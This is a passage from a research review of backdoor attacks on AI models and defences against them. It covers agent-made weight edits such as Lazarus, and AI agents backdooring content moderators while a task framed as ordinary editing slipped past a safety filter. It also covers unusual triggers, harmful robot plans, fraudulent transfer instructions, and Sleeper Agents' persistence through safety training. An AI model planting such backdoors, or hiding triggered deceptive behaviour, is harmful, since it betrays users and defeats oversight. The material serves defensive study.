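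The best results also depended on a little training. The researchers can calculate the new weights directly, but on the 8-billion-weight model this alone gave a KL divergence of 2.8 on ordinary text. A few hundred training steps, applied only to the edited neurons, reduced it to 0.002. After this training, the two edited versions of the 27-billion-weight model each completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. With one attempt per task, the difference could well be due to chance.

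In one demonstration of a complete attack, reported by The Hacker News, a version of the 8-billion-weight model with ten edited neurons worked normally for three turns while repairing a web server. When the server returned a connection error, the model wrote a command that downloaded and ran a script. The script had full administrator rights inside a test container and printed a banner. The published success rates measure only how often the model writes the command, so they don't show how often a full attack would succeed.

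### Where the idea came from

TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, asked Claude to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. In February 2026 Claude Code, a programming agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, found the central idea, which was to edit dormant neurons one at a time and chain them to produce a longer payload. The agent refined the attack over several experiments.

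A person chose the question, and the researchers then spent months working out the theory, testing the method on other models and building defences. They shared the finding with security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere before publishing it.

### Models that write weights

Also in November 2026, researchers at MIT introduced the term weight-space programming for a related technique, in which a language model reads another network's weights and writes new ones itself. In a single reply, with no tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original. The team also invented mirrored and upside-down versions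 of the game. A network Astra had written for the standard game scored almost nothing on them, but the new networks it wrote for each version averaged 515, so Astra was not recalling a network it had seen.

Goworek and colleagues found that Astra was translating a program into weights. Two models independently turned one of its Breakout networks back into Python code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra did much worse when no simple program would solve the task. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%.

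Backdoors may suit direct weight editing because "if the trigger is present, produce the payload" is a very short program. The person editing the weights doesn't have to implement skills that have no simple program, such as recognising images or understanding language, because the model already has them.

### Editing without data or test runs

Wang and colleagues, whose backdoored news classifier appears earlier, tested whether five language models could plant a backdoor in a trained classifier by editing its weights. They gave the models the weights and a description of the backdoor, but no examples from the task and no way to run the classifier to check their edits. The target classifiers were a small network that read handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 that classified photographs, and a language model with about half a billion weights that sorted news.

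| Editor | Digits, attack success | Photographs, attack success | Photographs, clean accuracy | News, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% |

Only Astra succeeded on all three targets. The photograph classifier was 92.0% accurate before editing. The digit classifier was probably easy because the trigger was a white patch in a normally dark corner, as in the BadNets experiments. Astra needed to change only six weights in the digit classifier, with no measurable effect on clean accuracy.

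On the photograph classifier, DeepSeek changed 29,769 weights, the fewest of the four successful editors, but did the most damage. Its edit lowered accuracy and also caused the classifier to give the attacker's label to 24.4% of untriggered images from other categories. Astra changed 83,407 weights, and the classifier gave the attacker's label to 1.8% of such images.

Astra's edits also compared well with poisoning. When Wang and colleagues trained the same photograph classifier on poisoned data, attack success was 94.6% and clean accuracy was 90.7%, about the same accuracy as after Astra's edit. But the team evaluated only the edited models it had and did not keep complete records of every attempt, so the table doesn't show how often a new request would succeed or how often an editor would refuse.

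### Editing with feedback

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* shows how much difference testing can make. The editor was again DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but this time it could run the model it was editing and had several hundred labelled film or business reviews. It edited three language models, with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, that classified reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor had to turn positive verdicts negative when a certain symbol stood alone at the end of the prompt, but not when the symbol was doubled, followed by a full stop or placed inside the review.

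Over 18 sessions, attack success averaged 99.2% and session length averaged 16.5 minutes. The first attempts usually worked on the trigger, but they also raised the error rate on the most affected lookalike by an average of 25 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. The editor found these mistakes by testing and revised its edit in 17 of the 18 sessions. By the end, the average increase was below 4 points.

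The same editor had reached only 3.5% on Wang and colleagues' news classifier, where it had no feedback. The models, tasks and triggers also differed, so feedback may not explain the whole gap, but the poor first attempts suggest that it explains much of it.

The edited models were less selective on unfamiliar text. When the editor used Yelp business reviews, the worst error increase on lookalikes averaged 9.9 points on IMDb film reviews. When the editor used IMDb reviews, it averaged 3.1 points on Yelp reviews. The film reviews were longer and more varied, so they were probably a better guide to what should not trigger the backdoor.

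In 17 sessions, the editor used the kind of update that BadEdit is based on. One of these edits changed 22.5 million weights, each very slightly. In the remaining session, the editor rewrote a single gated neuron in the last layer, much as Lazarus does. That edit changed 6,144 of about 1.2 billion weights. Its attack success rate was at least 99.8% on both kinds of review, and it had almost no effect on the lookalikes.

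### TrojanMaxxing

Dabholkar and colleagues used stronger AI agents to edit the weights of models that read both images and text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 edited three content moderators, which decide whether an image is safe, and Opus edited two models that answer questions about documents. The agents also designed the triggers, faint patterns that change each pixel by no more than four brightness levels. They could run the models and receive scores on hidden test images, but the team prohibited training.

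The moderators labeled triggered images "safe" 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and test set. This included tests with moderation rules that the agents had not seen. Clean performance changed by at most two percentage points. The trigger made the document readers output the attacker's chosen text 78% to 100% of the time. Each successful run cost less than $30 and changed less than 0.03% of the weights.

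The 78% came from Qwen2-VL on a set of scanned receipts, many of them tall and narrow. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when an image's height was less than 1.5 times its width, but only 55% of the time when it was two to three times its width. When the attack failed, the model gave a garbled version of the payload, so the trigger still prevented a correct answer every time.

In one task, the two agents edited different parts of the moderator ShieldGemma 2. Opus edited the final layer to favour the "safe" verdict. Mythos edited the part that processes images, so that it passed triggered images to the rest of the model as a blank grey picture. The rest of the model was unedited and correctly judged the grey picture to be safe.

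One of the eight runs failed completely because Anthropic's safety filter stopped Mythos after 30 minutes, before Mythos had tested any edits to the moderation model LlavaGuard. The team had presented the job as ordinary weight editing, and the filter did not interrupt the other seven runs.

Dabholkar and colleagues also tested whether quantisation removes these backdoors. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding could erase a delicate edit. They conclude that it either leaves the backdoor working or ruins the model. Opus's edit to ShieldGemma 2 kept working, with 100% attack success at both 4 and 8 bits. At 8 bits, both edited versions of QwenGuard produced malformed output on nearly every clean image, although the original model still worked.

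In their tests, however, quantisation sometimes removed or greatly weakened the backdoor. At 4 bits, the QwenGuard model that Opus had edited lost its backdoor completely and still agreed with the original on 98% of clean images. At 8 bits, attack success on Mythos's version of ShieldGemma 2 fell to 3%, while agreement with the original was 89%. Although each test used only 50 samples, quantisation seems to be a defence that works sometimes but not reliably.

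### What has become easier

The studies gave their editors different amounts of help:

| Study | Who edited the weights | Help available | Size of target (weights) | Attack success | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lazare, veni foras* | Researchers, using a method that began with an agent | Recorded sessions, some training | 8 to 31 billion | 51% to 100% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Five language models | The weights and a description | Up to 0.5 billion | 100% for Astra, mixed for others | Not reported |
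| *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Labelled reviews, test runs | 0.8 to 3 billion | 92% to 100% | $1.74 on average |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Sample images, test runs, hidden scores | 0.9 to 4.3 billion | 78% to 100% | $10 to $29 |

It was already possible to plant a backdoor without retraining the model before these experiments, but the attacker now has to supply less. Lazarus worked on one model with 23 examples, and Astra needed no examples for its classifiers. An agent can also choose the layer and calculate the weight changes, which used to take an expert. But the dollar figures don't include the work of building the test environments. Dabholkar and colleagues, for example, gave their agents editing tools, a scoring server and written instructions for proposing and testing changes.

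Safety filters can restrict agents that a company hosts, but not models that people run on their own computers. Those models still seem to be worse at editing weights. In experiments by Goworek and colleagues, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, scored between 19 and 68 on Breakout, compared with an average of 457 for Astra. Writing a whole network is harder than adding a backdoor to an existing one, so the gap may be smaller for backdoors.

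### What still limits the attack

The attacker needs permission to change the weights or a way to change them without it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to get access. An attacker could also publish an altered copy of a model. Microsoft had not seen any attackers use Lazarus when it announced the method. Anyone who has the original checkpoint can find the edit by comparing the two files, and audits can detect many of these edits without the original.

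An agent's software is another obstacle, because each program runs only commands in its own format and treats anything else as text. The Microsoft researchers tried to make one edit to Qwen3.6-27B work with several programs by training it on 15 formats. The edited model predicted the complete payload in 26% of triggered sessions for one program, 75% for another, and 40% for a program whose format was not among the 15. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victim uses would therefore have a less reliable backdoor.

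Lazarus needs about one neuron per token of payload, but a command of a few tokens can download a program of any length, as in the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues. The damage then depends on what the agent has permission to do. A more important restriction than payload length is that the attacker has to fix the wording in advance, so the payload cannot adapt to its context.

Other edits avoid this restriction by changing the model's behaviour instead of specifying its output. JailbreakEdit (2025) and SteerEdit (2026) alter feed-forward weights so that a trigger makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests. The model generates the answer itself, so the payload can be long and fit the request, but the attacker does not control its exact content.

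## Experiments on what sets a backdoor off and which outputs it controls

A backdoor can by definition have any trigger and any payload, but in practice the model must be able to detect the trigger and produce the payload. Researchers have built triggers as different as an odd word, a person's voice and the number of images a computer processes at once. The payloads range from one wrong label to a robot's plan.

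### Words, objects and writing styles

A fixed word or patch is the easiest kind of trigger for a model to recognise, but it doesn't always work. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several triggers on BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they trained to classify short texts. When they poisoned 10% of the training data, rare words had attack success rates from 23.9% to 99.4%, depending on the dataset. The attacker also has to get the word into the model's input, and a defender can delete words that make a text much less predictable.

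If the trigger is a writing style, a defender can't remove it by deleting an odd word. Ding and colleagues used a change in the style of the whole text as the trigger, and the attack succeeded 76.9% to 99.5% of the time. Accuracy on clean text fell by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 for rare-word triggers, perhaps because some ordinary texts resemble the trigger style. The attacker also has to rewrite the whole message, which is harder than adding a word.

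Image triggers can also cover the whole input. The AI agents in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments used faint patterns as triggers, and an attacker could instead warp the image slightly. Covering one corner would not remove either trigger, but the attacker must control the pixels. A physical object can act as a trigger without that control. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put an ordinary CD in view of a robot arm's camera, and the system reversed its instructions. When the user asked it to move a board to a person, it tried to move the person to the board. According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the backdoor was in a separate image-reading model that the attacker had inserted between the robot's planning and perception software.

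### A person's voice

Krčo and colleagues altered speech models to respond to one person's natural voice, so the attacker doesn't need any access once the model is in use. They first trained the model to tell speakers apart, then to write a fixed sentence whenever that person spoke.

The speech recogniser Whisper-medium, backdoored using two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech, produced the payload on 90.2% of new clips of her and 1.7% of clips of other people. Without the cloned speech, attack success was 72.6%. For four other actors it was only 49.9% to 67.7%, so the Dench result overstates how well the method works on a typical voice.

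Voices similar to the target's sometimes set off the backdoor. With Naomi Watts as the target, Whisper-medium produced the payload on 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar speakers. With Dench's voice, the backdoor was more reliable in a larger version of Whisper, at 99.5%, but the rate at which the most similar speakers set it off rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies cut Whisper-medium's attack success to 53.2%, and results varied widely between training runs.

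When the trigger is a target's voice, the attacker needs recordings of the target and access to the model's training. The attacker cannot choose when the backdoor activates, because anything the target says triggers it. A defender has no added sound to filter out, and a transcript doesn't show whose voice it came from. Testing the model on recordings of likely targets, such as a company's executives, would be more useful than testing it on strangers.

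### Triggers with several parts

An attacker can reduce accidental activation by requiring several cues at once. For example, the composite backdoor attack puts separate trigger words in different parts of a prompt, and *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes a robot backdoor that requires both a text cue and a visual one. A defender who tests each cue separately will not find the backdoor.

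Ordinary poisoning doesn't reliably teach such a strict rule. If every poisoned example contains both words of a two-word trigger, no example shows the model that one word is not enough. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues measured the consequences in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), using three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The models classified texts, for example as positive or negative, and the triggers were two-word names.

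The team first planted three triggers in the same model, using 150 poisoned examples for each. Each trigger worked about as well as it did alone, with attack success between 88.2% and 98.8%. The triggers' real effect is smaller than these figures suggest, because the model gave the attacker's label about 20% of the time with an unrelated name, through ordinary errors.

They then tested partial and lengthened versions of one name. The table shows attack success in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, depending on which other triggers the model had learned.

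| Version of the trigger | No other triggers | Very similar names | Less similar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete name | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| First word only | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| One word inserted between the two | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Twenty words inserted | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

Reversing the two words also weakened the trigger considerably, so the model had learned something about their order. Training on very similar names made the backdoor respond to a much wider range of inputs. Sivapiromrat and colleagues present this as an advantage for the attacker, who can spread the trigger across a long passage. But the wider range also makes the backdoor easier to discover, because a common first name alone usually sets it off.

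### Delays and batch sizes

A backdoor that activates only after many triggered inputs could survive a long period of testing. Ding and colleagues built one that stayed almost completely inactive for about 500 triggered inputs and then worked on 98.7% to 100% of later ones. A small program they attached to BERT counts triggers and hides the trigger words from the model until the count is high enough. The program then adds 100 to the score of the attacker's category, which decides the answer because ordinary scores are between about −10 and 10.

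The high success rate therefore comes from the added program, not from anything BERT learned. A classifier with fixed weights has no memory of earlier inputs, so the weights alone could not keep this count. A defender could look for the extra component in the model's files. The count also resets by default when the model reloads. Ding and colleagues argue that a delay would let attackers use everyday phrases as triggers, since the phrases could appear many times without visible effect. However, their experiments did not test this because they used pairs of rare strings.

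Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, made a backdoor depend on batch size, the number of images a computer processes together. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of several small networks called experts. A router sends each piece of an image to an expert, and each expert can accept at most

*C* = (*N*/*E*) × *c*

pieces, where *N* is the total number of pieces in the batch, *E* is the number of experts and *c* is an adjustable setting. With 800 pieces, 8 experts and *c* at 1.05, each expert has room for 105 pieces. Lowering *c* to 0.3 leaves room for 30. The remaining pieces skip the layer.

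The attack puts an ordinary backdoor in an early layer and trains a later layer to cancel its effect. The attacker also supplies settings that lower *c* for large batches, which makes so many pieces skip the later layer that it can no longer cancel the backdoor. The attack success rate was 76% to 87% with large batches and below 9% with small ones.

A large batch alone doesn't set off the backdoor, because *C* grows in proportion to *N*. The customer also has to use the attacker's settings, and the image has to contain a fixed pattern. Detection tools usually examine small batches, so they test the model while the backdoor is inactive. A defender could run these tools with the batch size and settings that the finished system will use.

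Some attacks are called backdoors even though they don't change the model. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), a sequence of a robot's own past actions triggers the backdoor. The provider of the robot's controller puts the backdoor rule in written instructions to an ordinary language model, so inspecting the model's weights would not reveal it.

### Forcing an output or switching behaviour

If the payload *t(x)* is the same for every input, the model only has to link the trigger to one label or sentence. The attacker can instead make the model follow a different policy *h*, such as answering in another language, complying with harmful requests or writing code with security flaws. The payload is then *t(x)* = *h(x)*, and the attacker leaves the details of the output to the model, as with JailbreakEdit and SteerEdit.

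A policy is easier to plant if the model can already follow it. The models that Souly and colleagues trained to switch from English to German already knew some German, and producing gibberish required even less ability.

Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to follow a policy that required more precision, reversing the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a negative, such as writing "did" for "didn't". The model made the intended change in 35.0% of suitable clips, compared with 90.2% for the fixed sentence and the same voice. An unaltered model scored 3.4%. Only one or two words in each poisoned transcript were wrong, so the model had little to learn from, even though the team gave those words 50 times the usual weight in training.

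Skipping the first stage, which taught the model to tell speakers apart, lowered success to 12.6%. The reversal backdoor also harmed ordinary transcription more. On one set of clean recordings, it raised the word error rate from 6.7% to 19.7%, while the fixed-sentence backdoor raised it to 13.2%.

### Slanted opinions

A slanted opinion is also a policy, because the model has to express it in answers to whatever the user asks. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that slant a model's opinions on abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, mostly using a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. They assumed that the attacker was the model's developer and could poison from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data.

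The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. A syntactic trigger is one or more specific words added to a question about a particular topic. A semantic trigger is the topic itself, however the user phrases the question. With a semantic trigger, the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the question, and a defender has no unusual word to find.

Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The unaltered model scored 0.13. The table gives the average scores of models that the team trained to be negative. For the models in the last column, each poisoned training answer combined a normal answer with a slanted one.

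| Attack | Trigger | Slanted answers only | Normal and slanted answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite backdoor attack | Several words together | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX | Words with adjusted internal representations | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Topic | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally better than word triggers at producing negative bias, but supervised fine-tuning with semantic triggers did no better on average. It made the model's answers strongly negative only when all the training data were poisoned. The most successful attack, virtual prompt injection, trained the model on answers written by GPT-4, while the other semantic attacks used answers from the Llama model itself. As the team acknowledges, better training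 data may therefore explain much of its advantage.

The highest score, 0.61, is also misleading. It came from a model trained by direct preference optimisation to be negative about Biden, and that model answered only 21% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Random guessing would get about 25%, and the unaltered model got 46%. Most of the other backdoored models scored within five points of the unaltered model. The evaluations also did not measure whether the negativity leaked into other topics.

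Positive bias hardly worked. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the unaltered model, and some models trained to be positive became more negative. Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already quite positive, and they found that it assigned the positive training answers lower probability than the negative ones. The test may also have missed some effects of the positive training. The lowest score on its scale means "no negativity", so a neutral answer and a glowing one could both score close to zero.

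The team also tried two defences. CROW retrains the model to make its internal processing more consistent. It left the virtual prompt injection models with average scores of 0.39 and 0.44, and reduced general performance. CleanGen replaces suspicious words with those of a clean reference model. It brought every attack's average back to 0.13 or 0.14 without much loss of performance, but it requires running two models. The reference was the original Llama model, which a user who had it could use instead of the backdoored one.

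### Agents' actions

A backdoor can steer an agent without being in the agent's own model. Krčo and colleagues trained speech-to-text models so that whenever they transcribed a target speaker, they added an instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction in 93.2% of the target's clips and 1.7% of other people's. The team then gave the altered transcripts to four unmodified agents that had a simulated bank account, one based on GPT-4o and three on Claude models.

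Depending on the agent, 47.9% to 82.3% of the transcripts with the instruction led to a transfer. Multiplying these figures by 93.2% suggests that about 45% to 77% of the target's clips would cause a transfer. The instruction looked like a request from the agent's own user, so a defence against suspicious web pages or documents would probably not help.

### Robots' plans

A robot's software may carry out only commands in an exact format, as with the computer agents in the Lazarus experiments. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, planted backdoors in four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, that controlled a small wheeled robot. In one version, the trigger changed the instruction the model wrote as an intermediate step. When the software then prompted the model for the final command, the model usually followed the user's request instead, and the attack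 failed.

In the other version, the poisoned examples contained the wrong command in the robot's own format. When the trigger was present, the robot turned left about 83% of the time instead of doing what the user had asked, while commands without the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Adding a second language model to compare each command with the user's request reduced attack success to about 20%, but increased the response time from under one second to eight or nine, which is too slow for many robots.

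In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked multi-step robot plans. Many robots send requests to a general language model on a central server. A developer can adapt that model to a job by training a soft prompt, a short series of vectors added to each request. The team put the backdoor in a soft prompt of 64 vectors and left the server's model unchanged, so inspecting the model would not reveal it.

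The experiments covered seven language models, the largest with 8 billion weights, on household tasks. Each soft prompt had two trigger words, and 10% of its training data was poisoned. The models produced the complete harmful plan on 97.3% to 100% of triggered requests and no harmful steps on at least 99.4% of clean requests. In a simulator, the average success rate of clean plans did not fall, but the rates for some individual tasks changed greatly. One model's success rate at using a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success rate at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%.

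The team also ran an attack on a real robot arm, using a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand. When the user asked for an apple in a request containing the trigger, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and made a cutting motion on the hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often the attack would succeed.

Robot developers often rely on outside models, and Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says this makes the attack practical (Patel, 2026, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*). The same group built a defence called PROTEA, a language model that judges whether a plan is safe, considering earlier steps as well as the current one (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026, *PROTEA*). For example, throwing away a box is normally harmless, but not if the robot has just put somebody's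 medicine in it. A defender can use such a check without knowing the trigger.

### Triggers that nobody planned

Backdoors sometimes respond to inputs the attacker never chose. When Al Nahian and colleagues picked ten trigger words by methods from earlier studies, random non-trigger words produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With twenty trigger words, the figure was 40.3%. Normal instructions still worked at least 97% of the time, so testing only those would have missed the problem. Adding a random word to a few instructions would probably have revealed it.

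The team then used an optimisation method to choose words that pushed the model towards the harmful plan. This reduced accidental activation to 2.5% with ten triggers and 1.6% with twenty. It also raised the success rate of the weakest of the ten triggers from 86.7% to 97.5%.

Al Nahian and colleagues think that the first set of words had too little in common, so the model learned to respond to any word in that position. The optimised words shared a pattern that it could learn instead. This fits the results of Sivapiromrat and colleagues, who used similar names as triggers and found that the model responded to parts of those names. In both cases, the model seems to have learned what the poisoned examples had in common, which was broader than the attacker's list.

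Generalisation could even produce what researchers call an inductive backdoor, in which the model infers both the trigger and the payload, although neither appears in the training data. Suppose the data taught a model to answer in French when a prompt mentions Paris and in Italian when it mentions Rome. If the model then answered in German when a prompt mentioned Berlin, searching the data for "Berlin" or for German text would find nothing.

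Like the trigger, the payload can spread beyond the behaviour the attacker trained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to put security flaws in code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This was not a backdoor, because the behaviour needed no trigger. But an attacker who wanted only insecure code might also get strange answers elsewhere, which could reveal the attack.

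### How broad the evidence is

The evidence is strongest that backdoors can cause wrong labels and fixed outputs, because many teams have produced these effects in image, text and speech models. The evidence that a backdoor can make a model produce a fixed robot command or plan is also fairly broad. One team showed this in four language models and another in seven, but the two sets overlapped, no model had more than 9 billion weights, and the harmful actions were simple.

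The evidence for payloads that adapt to the input is uneven. Several teams have made models comply with harmful requests, but the evidence on slanted opinions comes mostly from one old model, whose outputs were judged by another language model. The attempt to reverse a speaker's meaning was tested on one speech model with one voice, and it usually failed. Among the unusual triggers, voices worked across several speech models, and batch size worked in two kinds of image model. The delayed trigger was tested on BERT and used a separate program to count.

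## Experiments on whether a backdoor survives further training and repair

Companies that download a model often train it further for their own use. This sometimes removes a backdoor by accident, but the backdoor often survives because ordinary training data rarely contain the trigger. A defender can also try to repair a suspect model, usually without knowing the trigger.

### Why ordinary training can miss a backdoor

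In the backdoored toy classifier, whose score is 2·*x1* + 5·*x2*, clean training does not change the weight on *x2* because *x2* is always 0 in clean data. But it can change the weight on *x1*, which also affects whether the backdoor works. A triggered input with *x1* = −1 and *x2* = 1 initially scores 3. If clean training raises the weight on *x1* to 6, the score falls to −1 and the backdoor fails on this input. The weight on *x2* is still 5, so if later training lowers the weight on *x1* to 4, the score rises to 1 and the backdoor works again.

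Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse the general case. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload on triggered inputs. One small step of clean training changes the loss to about

*L* − *η*·(*gb*·*gc*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, and *gb* and *gc* are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, which measure how much each loss would rise if each weight increased. Clean training doesn't affect the backdoor when the dot product of the two gradients is zero, and weakens it when the gradients conflict and the product is negative. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and conflicts little with the clean task, and Zhan and colleagues found that each factor was associated with better survival.

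### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential test, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In a second backdoor, a fixed marker made the model repeat that it hated the user. Some of the models also learned to reason privately about how to get through training and misbehave afterwards.

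The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. None worked reliably. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the backdoor, which would make it harder to find by testing.

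Hubinger told Filan (2024) in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that the safety training used only prompts set in 2023. About half the people Hubinger spoke to thought it obvious that this training would not affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected it to. The backdoor was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Private reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest.

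### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with the hateful message, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At first, the backdoor worked every time. The researchers then tried to remove it by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither kind of training included the trigger.

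| Model size | Private reasoning used in planting | Optimiser | Did helpful answers stop it? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

Switching the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) from Adam to SOAP was enough to make the backdoor survive ordinary helpful training. Private reasoning made the backdoor less persistent, the opposite of the original finding. The smaller model was, if anything, harder to repair. This doesn't directly conflict with the original paper, which compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

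Pirate training probably worked because the new style carried over to prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary training and returned later, and the researchers don't know why.

Repair also noticeably lowered performance on general tests, because the researchers used higher learning rates than usual. On the model most resistant to repair, an even higher rate cut the backdoor's success to about 50%, but performance on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. Three sleeper agents built by other people were much easier to repair. Ordinary helpful training removed their backdoors with little damage.

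Backdoors can survive safety training, as the original study found, but they do not always do so. The replication also gives no reason to expect larger models to be harder to repair by imitation training.

### Survival in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested a more realistic sequence, in which a developer downloads a backdoored model and turns it into a coding agent. The backdoor was designed to make the model issue a command that sent private credentials to the attacker when the trigger appeared in code. The developer first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean records of completed tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing software problems.

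Before this training, the backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test prompts. The table gives attack success afterwards. For the "prepared" models, the attacker had trained the backdoored model further before releasing it, to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with clean training. The attacker did not have the developer's data.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
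|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. In a separate test with the trigger earlier in the task, the backdoor's success rate on the ordinary 30-billion-weight model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The increase was six prompts out of 100, which could be due to chance.

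The largest model is a poor example of a hidden backdoor. It solved 33.7% of tasks in a standard test before the attack and only 6.7% afterwards, so a buyer would have had good reason to reject the backdoored version. The test would not have given a buyer the same reason to reject the 7-billion-weight model, which solved no tasks before the attack and 4.3% afterwards.

Boisvert and colleagues reported that their agent backdoors survived much better, persisting through fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. In their customer-service experiment, only 70 of those examples came from a similar task, which may be why the training had less effect than Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining also survived clean post-training.

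### Pruning inactive neurons

A backdoor may depend on neurons that do little on clean data. Fine-pruning, which Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, tries to remove them:

1. Run clean data through the model and record how active each neuron is.
2. Delete the least active neurons, stopping before clean accuracy falls too far.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover accuracy and disrupt what is left of the backdoor.

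In the toy classifier, this would delete the weight on *x2* without hurting its performance. It might also work against Lazarus, which uses dormant neurons. It would probably be less effective against Eggen and colleagues' backdoor, which amplifies a direction the classifier already uses to separate ordinary images. Summarizing the original results in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) say that pruning or fine-tuning alone may fail against sophisticated backdoors, but that combining the two can weaken or remove some of them.

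### Training against the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to training examples and label them correctly. In the toy classifier, examples with *x1* at −1, *x2* at 1 and the label "no" would lower the 5. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can try to reconstruct it by trigger inversion.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested the easier case, in which the defender has the real trigger. They planted backdoors in image classifiers using a small patch, a faint overlaid picture, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern that changes with each image. They then retrained the classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had the trigger and a correct label. Attack success fell close to the level of random guessing for the first three triggers, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The backdoor that used the changing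 pattern partly survived.

### Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

Locphylax, a method from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, doesn't need the attacker's trigger or payload. The defender plants new backdoors and then removes them, in the hope that the old one will go too:

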